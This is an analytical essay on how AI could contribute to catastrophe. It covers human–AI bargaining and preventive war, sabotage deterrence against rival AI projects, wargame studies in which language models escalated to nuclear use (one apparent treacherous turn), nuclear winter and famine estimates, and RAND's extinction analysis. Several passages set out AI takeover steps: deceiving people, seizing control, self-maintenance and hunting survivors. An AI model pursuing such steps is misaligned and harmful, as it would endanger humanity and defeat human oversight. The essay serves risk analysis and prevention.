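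One reason wars happen anyway is that the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 70 percent chance and people think they have a 60 percent chance. The AI will want at least 0.56 of what there is to share and people at least 0.48, which adds up to more than the whole. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, and there has been no earlier war to learn from. Both sides would have a reason to bluff. Many people might not believe that an AI could fight at all, and so put their own chance of winning at 100 percent.

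This explanation works less well for a ruinous war. If both sides expected war to destroy more than half of everything, each would expect less than half of what there is now even from certain victory, so there would always be a deal that both preferred. But the prospect of ruin deters both sides only if both would suffer from it, and an AI might lose very little in a nuclear winter because it doesn't need food.

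Wars also happen because one side cannot trust the other to keep a bargain. Suppose people and an AI are dividing a pot worth 1 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. The AI's chance of winning will rise from 30 percent this year to 80 percent next year. If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56 a year, which comes to 5.6 over ten years. If they keep the peace, the AI can demand at least 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64 a year, from next year, leaving them at most 0.36. Even if the AI gave them everything in the first year, ten years of peace would bring them at most 1 + 9 × 0.36, or 4.24, so on these figures they would do better to attack first.

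The AI could solve the problem by promising not to use its later strength, but only if someone could enforce the promise, and nobody could. The AI may therefore foresee an attack by people and strike first. Goldstein's historical example is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from gaining a weapon that would change the balance of power between them. Sudden jumps in power are the most dangerous, because a gradual shift leaves time to renegotiate. A fast takeoff would thus make war more likely even if the AI had no wish to fight, because people would have a motive to destroy it early.

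The obvious compromises have the same problem. Agreeing to let an AI improve itself a little gives it a little more power to demand better terms, while agreeing to fit an off-switch weakens the AI and encourages people to ask for more concessions.

Goldstein's last cause concerns how far a war would spread once it began. The two sides may each prefer a limited war but expect the other to fight a total one. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, holding back is worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same.

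Human enemies have often managed this by relying on boundaries that both could see, such as a coastline, the difference between soldiers and civilians, or the first use of a nuclear weapon. An AI may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return, and its data centres may stand in the middle of human cities. Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that governments publish price lists for the destruction of cities. In the new version, each human city would be matched with a cluster of computers, which is an ugly idea but would give the two sides equivalent targets to spare.

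Goldstein also recommends slowing the growth of AI ability, measuring it better, and giving AIs property rights so that they gain from trade. Redwood proposes deals with AIs for similar reasons. An AI with less than a 1 percent chance of getting control has few better options than an agreement. People would therefore be in a good position to offer one, but they would also have to convince the AI that they would keep their side of the deal.

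Goldstein says that the bargaining model loses its interest when one side is vastly stronger, and compares that case to people stepping on anthills. If *p* is close to 1 and the AI would lose almost nothing by fighting, it has no reason to accept less than almost everything. So the model explains how people might come to fight an AI they could defeat. It also applies only if the AIs act together to some extent. Goldstein answers that guerrilla war does not require a government, but it is still unclear why AIs built by competing companies would all take the same side.

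### A government that fears a rival's AI

Power shifts, real or imagined, can also cause wars between states. A government might attack because it believed a rival was about to build an AI that nobody could resist, even if no such AI was possible.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang build a theory of deterrence on this fear. They argue that a state trying to build superintelligence threatens all the others, because it could lose control of the AI and endanger everybody, or keep control and have everybody else at its mercy. Other states will therefore sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this will not try. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

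They arrange the possible forms of sabotage as an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is spying on the developers. The second is covert sabotage, such as stealing the model, spoiling its training or making its chips fail. The third is open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and the fourth is missile strikes on the same targets. The highest is attacks on many data centres at once, or threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

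Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any state could protect itself. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one could take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get in. They conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, and that it could postpone superintelligence without long treaty negotiations.

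The weak point of deterrence by sabotage is its trigger. A state relying on nuclear deterrence responds to a missile launch or an explosion, but one relying on sabotage has to respond to progress inside a company's computers, which is gradual and mostly invisible from outside. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less and have to decide faster. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize part of this difficulty. They list setting escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems", meaning problems with unclear requirements and no final solution.

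An unclear trigger could lead to many mistaken attacks. As an invented example, suppose that one large AI project in twenty is a bid for dominance, and that spies correctly identify 90 percent of those bids but wrongly accuse 10 percent of the other projects. Out of a thousand projects, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects. If every flagged project were attacked, about two attacks in three would hit the wrong target, and the victims would know they had done nothing to deserve it.

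Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, which gives saboteurs cover. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage, but a government could also mistake an ordinary bug for an attack and retaliate. And sabotage that nobody notices does little to deter the next project.

Attacks on the upper rungs could lead to nuclear war. A missile aimed at a data centre in China or the United States would hit the territory of a nuclear power, whose commanders might not know what kind of warhead it carried until it landed. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are probably unnecessary. To make escalation less likely, they want the powers to agree on what each rung means, accept inspections, and build data centres far from cities. These precautions are sensible, but they would help least in the case the theory was designed for, when a government thinks it is about to lose permanently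 and its cyberattacks have failed.

Their own account of how leaders think adds to this worry. They expect officials in a race to tolerate a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of AI if the alternative is falling behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Officials who would accept a 10 percent risk with AI might accept a similar risk with nuclear weapons.

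In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), Singer, who writes about war and technology, explains why AI might provoke such thinking more than earlier weapons did. In other arms races, second place has been worth having. Between 1908 and 1912, Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, and its navy remained a serious threat. China has about 600 nuclear warheads to the United States' 3,700, enough to deter an attack. But leaders now talk about AI as a race in which the winner takes everything, perhaps permanently, so any advance by a rival can seem to leave one last chance to respond.

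They may be wrong about that, as leaders have been before. In the 1950s, Americans believed that the Soviet Union had more bombers than they did, and later that it had more missiles. Both beliefs were false. A rival's progress in AI is harder to judge, because it can't be counted the way ships and missiles can. The World Economic Forum (2018) quotes a nuclear specialist at RAND, an American research institute, who warned that people who think they will lose if they hesitate may get "itchier trigger fingers". The specialist said AI would then be making war more likely with humans still in control.

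History gives some reason for calm. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries got their bombs. Israel did bomb the Iraqi reactor, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Governments seem to consider preventive war against a strong rival much more often than they start one. It is unclear whether they would hold back from attacking a project they thought would end their power for good.

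### What language models do in a simulated crisis

Wars can also start by mistake. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, learned that technicians could not find them on radar, and wondered why anyone would start a nuclear war with only five. He correctly reported that the alarm was false. An AI advising Petrov's superiors might have calmed them or frightened them, and researchers have begun to test which is more likely.

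In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and a nuclear move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming a more violent one.

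In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and aimed at military forces. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
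| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model used any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. After a nuclear move, the opponent backed down only about a quarter of the time.

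The most useful result is that GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. Without one, it crossed the tactical threshold 17 percent of the time and lost every game against another model. With one, it crossed the threshold every time and won three-quarters of its games. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns, and its opponent predicted more restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike. From the outside this looks like a treacherous turn, but the model may have had no plan and only reacted to the approaching end of the game. Someone who tested it only in games without deadlines would have thought it was peaceful.

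Payne's rules explain some of the violence. The side that takes the more violent action generally gains territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough gain wins the game. Mutual destruction happens only when both sides choose all-out war in the same turn. A player who took these rules seriously would escalate, and no people played the game for comparison. Payne also described one of the two leaders as a risk-taker and, in some scenarios, told the models that their opportunity might not return. Twenty-one games are also too few to estimate rates precisely.

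Singer writes that the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", which is also easy to misread because Payne's 95 percent is a share of games, not of decisions.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counted decisions and found far less nuclear use. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI gave eight models 151 short scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country each model was advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the answers about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time and chose threats 8 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the model.

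The two results conflict less than they seem to. An average game in Payne's tournament lasted about sixteen turns, so the two players made about 32 choices in total. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of games would include at least one. The remaining difference probably comes from the setting. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, but Payne gave it an opponent, a history of broken promises and a score, while Jensen and colleagues gave it a single multiple-choice question. A real crisis is more like the game in that respect, but a real leader would not gain territory by being the first to escalate.

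Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers to the same question about escalation agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An adviser like that is dangerous even if its average recommendation is moderate, because an official who asks once would not know whether the answer was typical. Models chose a threat or strike 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect the countries' actual policies. This study had no human comparison either.

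### Why people might launch anyway

Singer argues that experiments of this kind focus on the wrong decision-maker. No government is likely to let an AI launch nuclear weapons. Political leaders trust their own judgement too much to hand over the most important decision of their lives, and dictators trust theirs even more. American law calls for a human to be involved in the decision, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that AI should never have authority to launch. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control.

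Armed forces also have little use for AI in this role. They want it for finding and hitting moving targets, while most nuclear targets are large, fixed and chosen in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

This is convincing about the next few years but less so about all future AI, because it depends on leaders continuing to think they know better than the machine. In Bostrom's story, as in *AI 2027*, leaders lose that belief after the machine builds a long record of good results.

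Singer warns about how AI affects the people who make the decisions. Fake images have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Armed forces are preparing to deceive each other's AI systems, and two such systems will probably first meet for real in a war, where nobody can predict the result. New missiles that use AI to steer around defences could cut the time for deciding on a response from 15–30 minutes to under ten. Petrov's doubts were useful because he still had time to think. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, likewise argues that AI's main effect is on how people think about escalation and risk.

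None of this proves that AI has raised the chance of nuclear war by any particular amount, and AI might also catch a false alarm that a tired officer would have believed. But a leader with six minutes to decide, doubtful evidence and an AI adviser that gives a different answer each time could start a nuclear war even if no AI had that goal.

### Which of these needs an unbeatable AI

Only the scenario with a patient AI depends on the AI becoming strong enough to expect to win. It delays its attack until then, so the scenario fails if it never becomes that strong or if people find it first. An AI in a hurry may attack with poor odds because it expects its chances to get worse. People might attack a growing AI while they could still defeat it. A government might attack a rival's project just because it believes the AI will be unbeatable. A crisis that runs out of control doesn't require superintelligence.

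Showing that no AI could ever dominate the world would therefore rule out the best-known version of the sudden scenario, but not the others. A government that accepted this conclusion would also have less reason to bomb anyone's data centres. A forecaster cannot use an AI's invincibility to explain a war that began because somebody was afraid. Such a war would be fought with the weapons that exist when it starts, against people who can fight back, so the forecaster would have to show that those weapons could do enough damage to cause a collapse.

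## Work out how quickly the physical damage would kill

Nuclear war is the best-studied way for existing weapons to bring down civilization, whether an AI or a frightened government starts it. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) reports about 9,615 deployable warheads as of June 2025. The explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people within days. If the scientists who predict a nuclear winter are right, hunger could then kill several billion more, but that would take years.

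### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires across a wide area. If there is enough to burn and the wind is weak, the fires can merge into a *firestorm*, which draws in air from all sides and sends up a powerful column of smoke. The smoke contains black soot, which absorbs sunlight.

The effect of the soot depends on how high it gets. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and settling remove most of it within days or weeks. The stratosphere above has almost no rain and little vertical mixing, so soot can stay there for years. Sunlight also heats the soot and the air around it, which lifts it higher. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose this way and stayed up for many months. Those fires show that the mechanism is real, but they added at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, while the nuclear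 scenarios involve millions.

Less sunlight then reaches the ground, the land cools, rainfall declines, and crops ripen late or die. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the effects on people's food supply. They calculated the weather after six possible wars and used it in models of crops and fisheries.

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
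|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five are wars between India and Pakistan. In the last, the United States and its allies fight Russia, with attacks on China as well.

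In the smallest war, farmland cools by up to 1.5°C, and the main crops yield 7 percent fewer calories over the first five years. That would be a bigger shortfall than any since the United Nations began keeping records in 1961. In the largest war, farmland loses around 70 percent of its sunlight and cools by up to 14.8°C. Crop calories fall by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years, and the cooling lasts more than a decade.

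The last column shows the number of people the remaining food could not keep alive. To calculate it, Xia and colleagues assumed that countries stop trading food, that all stored food is gone after the first year, and that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals. They also assumed that food within each country is divided so that as many people as possible get just enough to live on and the rest get none.

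With 47 million tonnes of soot, the number of deaths would depend on what governments did as well as on the climate. If every country kept its own food, 2.5 billion people would starve. There would be enough for everybody if the world shared its food equally, wasted none at home and fed no crops to livestock, but such generosity is unlikely after a nuclear war. In the largest war, sharing could not save everyone, because the world's food calories would fall by more than 70 percent even with no household waste.

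The model could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out farmers switching to hardier crops or building greenhouses, which would save lives. It also leaves out shortages of fuel or fertilizer, and crop damage from ultraviolet light. Hot soot speeds up the destruction of the ozone layer, which normally blocks much of that light. The soot itself blocks some ultraviolet at first, but more reaches the ground as the soot thins. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* describes earlier simulations with 150 million tonnes of soot, in which the world lost about 75 percent of its ozone at the peak.

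### Would the soot get that high?

Two groups of scientists modelled the same war, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty bombs about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) explains that Mills and colleagues, from universities and a civilian research centre, predicted a global nuclear winter, while Reisner and colleagues, from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, predicted none.

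In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues simulated fireballs, spreading fires and rising smoke, whereas earlier studies had estimated how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it. The effect on global temperature was small and, after five years, could not be distinguished from normal variation.

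The two sides disagree mainly about whether the fires could lift soot high into the atmosphere. They mostly agree about what the soot would do once it was there. When Reisner and colleagues started the climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot already 9 to 13 kilometres up, they got cooling similar to that in the earlier studies.

The climate scientist Alan Robock and two colleagues, who had worked on the earlier studies, objected that the Los Alamos simulations used too little fuel and too much wind, stopped too soon, and left out the heat released when clouds form. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner and colleagues answered that they had now tried a range of fuel loads, that their wind of 2.4 metres per second was slow enough for a firestorm, and that most of the soot able to rise high does so early. They accepted that the effect of clouds needed more research and that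 their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

The objection about clouds is the most damaging. When water vapour in a smoke column condenses, it releases heat that pushes the column higher. In later simulations, moist columns rose much higher than dry ones, and a relative humidity of around 50 percent was enough for a firestorm to put soot into the stratosphere. Much of the world is at least that humid for most of the year. The Los Alamos result therefore now depends mainly on the claim that no firestorm would form. That claim depends on building materials, so it could hold in some cities and not in others.

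Reisner's group also studied only the war at the top of the table, which involves a hundred small bombs. Its result is little evidence of what would happen in a war with 4,400 larger ones, which might burn wooden suburbs, oil refineries and factories on three continents. The study is therefore not a reason to dismiss the prospect of five billion deaths.

Other models of small wars have given results in between. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* also simulates the smoke from individual fires, and reports that the climate effects of the India–Pakistan war would last about four years, compared with eight to fifteen in earlier work. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes severe effects from even a small war, calculated with a British climate model. More climate models would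 help, but they will not settle the argument unless they also simulate the fires accurately.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, traces the split to the 1980s and argues that money and strategy help explain it. The sceptics have mostly worked at laboratories that design nuclear weapons, while scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe effects. If destroying an enemy would also starve the attacker, a first strike makes less sense, and so does spending money to prepare for one. This history is a good reason to want independent checks, but it isn't evidence of how high smoke rises, and Ross concedes that neither side has been politically neutral. A United Nations scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war should report in 2027.

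### How uncertain is the whole chain?

The US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the evidence. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) contains no original modelling and leaves out radioactive fallout. It identifies the greatest uncertainty near the beginning of the chain, in how cities burn and what they emit, and at the end, in how people respond to the damage. It also notes that uncertainty builds up from one link to the next.

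A simplified formula for the first few links shows how quickly it can build up:

soot in the stratosphere = fuel in the burned area × share that burns × soot per tonne burned × share that rises high enough

Suppose the best guesses put 5 million tonnes in the stratosphere, but each of the four numbers could be half or twice its best guess. The total would be only about 0.3 million tonnes if all four were half, and 80 million if all four were twice. All four are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, but this range runs from almost no effect to a famine that kills billions.

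The size of the war is also uncertain. The largest of the committee's four baseline scenarios has 2,000 warheads, less than half the 4,400 in Xia's worst case. The committee thought countries would be more likely to use about half their weapons than all of them, as some earlier studies had assumed, but it said the real numbers could be much higher or lower. The figure of five billion deaths is therefore close to a worst case, though people often quote it as the expected result of any war between the United States and Russia.

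Brian Toon, who co-wrote the first nuclear winter paper in 1983 and worked with Xia on the famine estimates, chose this uncertainty as the subject of a lecture at Stanford University in October 2026. The announcement, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), gives estimates of deaths ranging from none to everyone on Earth. It adds that environmental damage and social breakdown together could kill ten times as many people as the explosions.

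It seems that a large nuclear war could well cause a global famine, that a small one might, and that nobody can yet give reliable odds for either.

### The war is fast and the famine is slow

The table below gives the timing of a large war, using the figures from Xia and colleagues and the National Academies.

| Event | Time after the war begins |
|---|---|
| Explosions and fires | Hours to about a week |
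| Less sunlight reaches the ground | Almost at once |
| Rainfall patterns change | 10 to 14 days |
| Stored food runs out | Within the first year |
| Farmland is coldest | One to two years |
| Harvests are smallest | Three to four years |
| Farmland warms up again | More than ten years |

A week of war could determine what happens over the next decade, but most of the deaths would come in the second year or later. In the meantime, people could slaughter livestock, ration grain, plant different crops and argue about who should get the food. Some of those decisions might save hundreds of millions of lives.

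*Collapse*, meaning a breakdown of food, power, trade and government, could come much sooner than the famine. Countries that had lost their main cities might have no working government within a day. Elsewhere, countries that import most of their food would be in trouble once shipments stopped, long before the weather ruined a harvest. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could sharply raise food prices and bring down water and power systems far from any explosion. It is therefore plausible that a large nuclear war would cause global collapse within weeks, but not that it would kill most of humanity in that time.

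A nuclear winter would block sunlight, so an AI whose computers ran on solar panels would lose most of its electricity, although it would not starve.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

In May 2025 three RAND researchers, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

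They examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate, and found nuclear weapons the least likely to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, it could not hit everybody directly or contaminate all the farmland with fallout. Burning the most fuel-rich places would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. Vermeer expects that some people would survive the resulting winter and might rebuild the population. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, also considers it unlikely that nuclear war would kill everyone directly.

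The RAND team reached no conclusion about pathogens. They thought an engineered pandemic could plausibly threaten extinction, but an AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive.

The climate case was the strongest challenge to the RAND team's hypothesis. The team concluded that releasing enough of certain industrial gases could in principle make the Earth too hot for anyone to live on. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team calling this "a true extinction threat", though they were unsure what AI would contribute to it. It would require chemical production on a huge scale, and people would have to fail to notice or stop it.

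In all three cases, the team decided, an AI would need four things:

1. It would have to aim at extinction.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that do the damage.
3. It would have to persuade or deceive people for long enough to finish.
4. It would have to keep running without people to maintain it.

The last requirement affects the timing most, because an AI would have to replace its engineers before it killed them. At today's pace, it would take years to build robots that could run power stations, repair computers and make more robots, and people would see this happening, as they do in *AI 2027*.

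The last survivors would also be much harder to kill than the first victims. People who lived through one attack because they were on a remote island would have a good chance of living through the next for the same reason. Even if the attacks were unrelated, and each killed 99 percent of the people still alive, about 800,000 out of eight billion would be left after two attacks and 8,000 after three. The RAND team acknowledged that an attacker might combine methods, for instance by using nuclear weapons against places a disease had missed, but each extra stage would need its own weapons and time.

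### An AI that already has control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of these dangers, published a reply called *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It first objects that RAND tried to guess what a superintelligence would do and had no reason to stop at three methods. Its more interesting argument is that an attacker seldom takes over a country by killing everybody in it. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after Germany bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI could likewise take control with a show of force, then bring about extinction by any means and as slowly as it liked.

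One reader objected in the comments that this changed the question. The reader said that RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could kill everyone, and that losing control of AI would not make nuclear weapons any more capable of doing so. The Observatory replied that control makes killing much easier, since a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, and that an AI might have billions of years to finish.

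The commenter correctly describes what RAND set out to study, but the Observatory is right that this leaves out an important route. If an AI controlled every army and every farm, survivors on remote islands would be safe only until it sent a ship. However, the Rotterdam example leaves out the hardest part, which is gaining the power to make a convincing threat. Germany had already invaded the Netherlands with a large army and could have bombed more cities. An AI would need an equally convincing threat, so the argument assumes the second step of the sudden scenario, in which ability becomes unbeatable power.

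The Observatory's argument makes extinction more plausible, but it also weakens the case for a *sudden* collapse. An AI that can take as long as it likes does not need to kill everyone on the same day. It might keep people alive for decades because they were useful, or because it had no urgent reason to kill them.

### How long would waste heat take?

An AI in control might also kill people without trying to. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat, and an AI-run economy could use a great deal of energy. A rough calculation shows how long this heat would take to matter.

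People now use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts of heating for each square metre of the Earth's surface, which has an area of about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. So:

heating from doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁵ watts

1.9 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 2 × 10¹³ ≈ 95

Energy use would have to grow about 95-fold to have the same effect. Six doublings multiply it by 64 and seven by 128, so this would take between six and seven years if energy use doubled every year.

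How soon the heat would kill depends almost entirely on how quickly energy use doubles. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, it would take about 230 years. If it doubled every month, as in the fastest economy Hanson imagined, it would take under seven months. With self-copying factories that doubled every day, it would take a week, which is about the speed of the construction projects in Bostrom's takeover story. The physics of heat adds very little delay, so anyone who proposes a fast version has to justify how quickly machines could mine, refine and build.

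That level of heating would not kill everyone. Doubled carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 3°C in the long run, which would be very harmful but survivable for most people. The full warming would also take decades, because the oceans warm slowly. But the growth might not stop there, and three more years of yearly doubling would produce eight times as much heat. If temperature kept rising in proportion, the eventual warming would be about 24°C, and most of the planet would be uninhabitable. This calculation is too simple to be a forecast, but it puts the lethal stage roughly ten years after the growth began, plus the time the oceans needed to warm.

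The calculation fits nuclear fission, nuclear fusion or power beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. At an average of 40 watts per square metre over day and night, panels producing 1.9 × 10¹⁵ watts would cover about a third of the world's land, so people would lose their farms before they got too hot.

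For the first few years, the climate would show almost no sign of the danger. After three doublings, energy use would be eight times today's, but the heat would still be less than a tenth of that from doubled carbon dioxide. Everyone would, however, see the new power stations and factories. If people let them spread for six years, they would already have lost control of the AI or willingly handed over control.

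The RAND team concluded that extinction was implausible unless somebody was trying to cause it. That seems right for the three cases they studied, but not for an AI that overheated the planet as a side effect of its industry.

### What survivors would need

After the largest war Xia modeled, the food supply could still support about 1.4 billion people at the end of the second year, roughly the world's population around 1870. Harvests in the next two years would be smaller still, so the number could fall further, but even a much lower number would be far from extinction.

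Survivors would need food for about ten years, and they could not get it all from storage. At 1,911 kilocalories a day, the minimum in Xia's calculation, a person needs about 200 kilograms of grain a year. Feeding eight billion people for even five years would take eight billion tonnes, which is nearly three times the world's annual cereal harvest and more than any government is going to store.

The alternative is to produce food that needs less warmth or light. Researchers on *resilient foods* study cold-tolerant crops, seaweed, mushrooms, protein from microbes, and sugar made from wood. Xia and colleagues left these out of their model. They thought such foods could save lives if the production systems were already operating, but that it would be hard to make all the changes in time for the second year. A factory design tested before the war could therefore be far more useful than even a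 very good idea that came after it.

Location would matter a great deal. Australia does comparatively well in Xia's model because its main crop, wheat, suffers little from the cooling there, and New Zealand also does better than most countries. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, a 2025 study of the New Zealand city of Palmerston North, calculates how much of the population's food could come from land in and around the city. It assumes that crop yields would be about 92 percent of normal after the smallest war and 39 percent after the largest, so even one of the safest places on Earth could lose more than half of its harvest. The study also considers the water, fertilizer and expertise a city would need.

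Good farmland might not be enough to feed people if machines stopped working. *No Place to Hide?* distinguishes disasters that block sunlight from those that destroy infrastructure, most likely through a long failure of the electricity grid. Without electricity, people lose cold storage, transport and the factories that make fertilizer. A nuclear war or an AI attack could cause both kinds of disaster at once, and an island where crops could still grow might have no diesel for its tractors.

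Given enough time, very few people could repopulate the world. Vermeer suggests that a few thousand might be enough. If one person in 10,000 survived, there would be 800,000 people left, and if their number grew by 1 percent a year, it would reach eight billion again after about 930 years. But a town of 50,000 would have only about five survivors, and they might never find anybody else. Recovery would therefore depend on how many survivors lived close enough together to share work and skills and have children.

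Small populations are also fragile. According to the passages in The Sociable, the RAND team warned that the risk of extinction could remain high even if enough people survived to rebuild, because they would be much less able to cope with the next natural disaster. A deep collapse is therefore more dangerous than it would seem from the number of survivors, though it is not necessarily permanent.

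An AI that was still running after its attack could make the collapse permanent. If it could maintain itself, it might hunt down survivors whenever they lit a town or built a radio. After a war that governments had blundered into, nobody would be trying to stop survivors from planting crops once the sky cleared. The chance that humanity avoids a permanent loss, which Sienicki and Sienicki call *Q*, could therefore be high after the war and close to zero after the AI attack, even if both killed the same number of people in the first year.

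## Set the gradual accounts beside the sudden one

The sudden scenario builds up to an attack or a war. Several writers think AI could ruin humanity's prospects without either, through changes that most people would welcome at the time. Their gradual accounts differ from one another almost as much as from the sudden one.

### How to compare pathways

Gradual and sudden accounts of AI catastrophe can both be true. AI could slowly take over most jobs and also seize power in an afternoon, and the slow change could make the seizure easier. If a country has spent ten years handing control of its army's supplies and communications to AI, a hostile AI has less left to capture. So a forecaster should first ask whether the two pathways exclude each other or whether one could lead to the other.

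Where the two accounts do compete, an event favours one only if it was more likely under that account than under the other. Suppose hackers use AI to shut down a city's hospitals. People who expect a sudden takeover and people who expect a slow decline might both have given this an 80 percent chance, so it supports neither view. Now suppose a company catches its AI copying itself to a hidden server. If the first group had given this a 60 percent chance and the second group 20 percent, the odds in favour of the sudden account triple. But people seldom state such numbers before the event.

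The accounts being compared also need to end in the same outcome. Someone who finds a slow slide into permanent disempowerment more likely than sudden extinction may only be judging that disempowerment is more likely than extinction, regardless of speed.

Chin compares risks by whether anyone intends the harm, how many AIs take part, and whether the chain of causes is linear. In a gradual loss of control, nobody has to intend the harm, many AIs contribute, and effects strengthen their own causes. In Chin's example, companies adopt capable AI widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually they cannot afford what they need to survive. There is no single event to prevent, so Chin puts much of the protection late in the chain, in managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

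### Many small failures and one trigger

Kasirzadeh finds three differences between decisive risk, with its one abrupt event, and accumulative risk, with its many smaller harms and final trigger.

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
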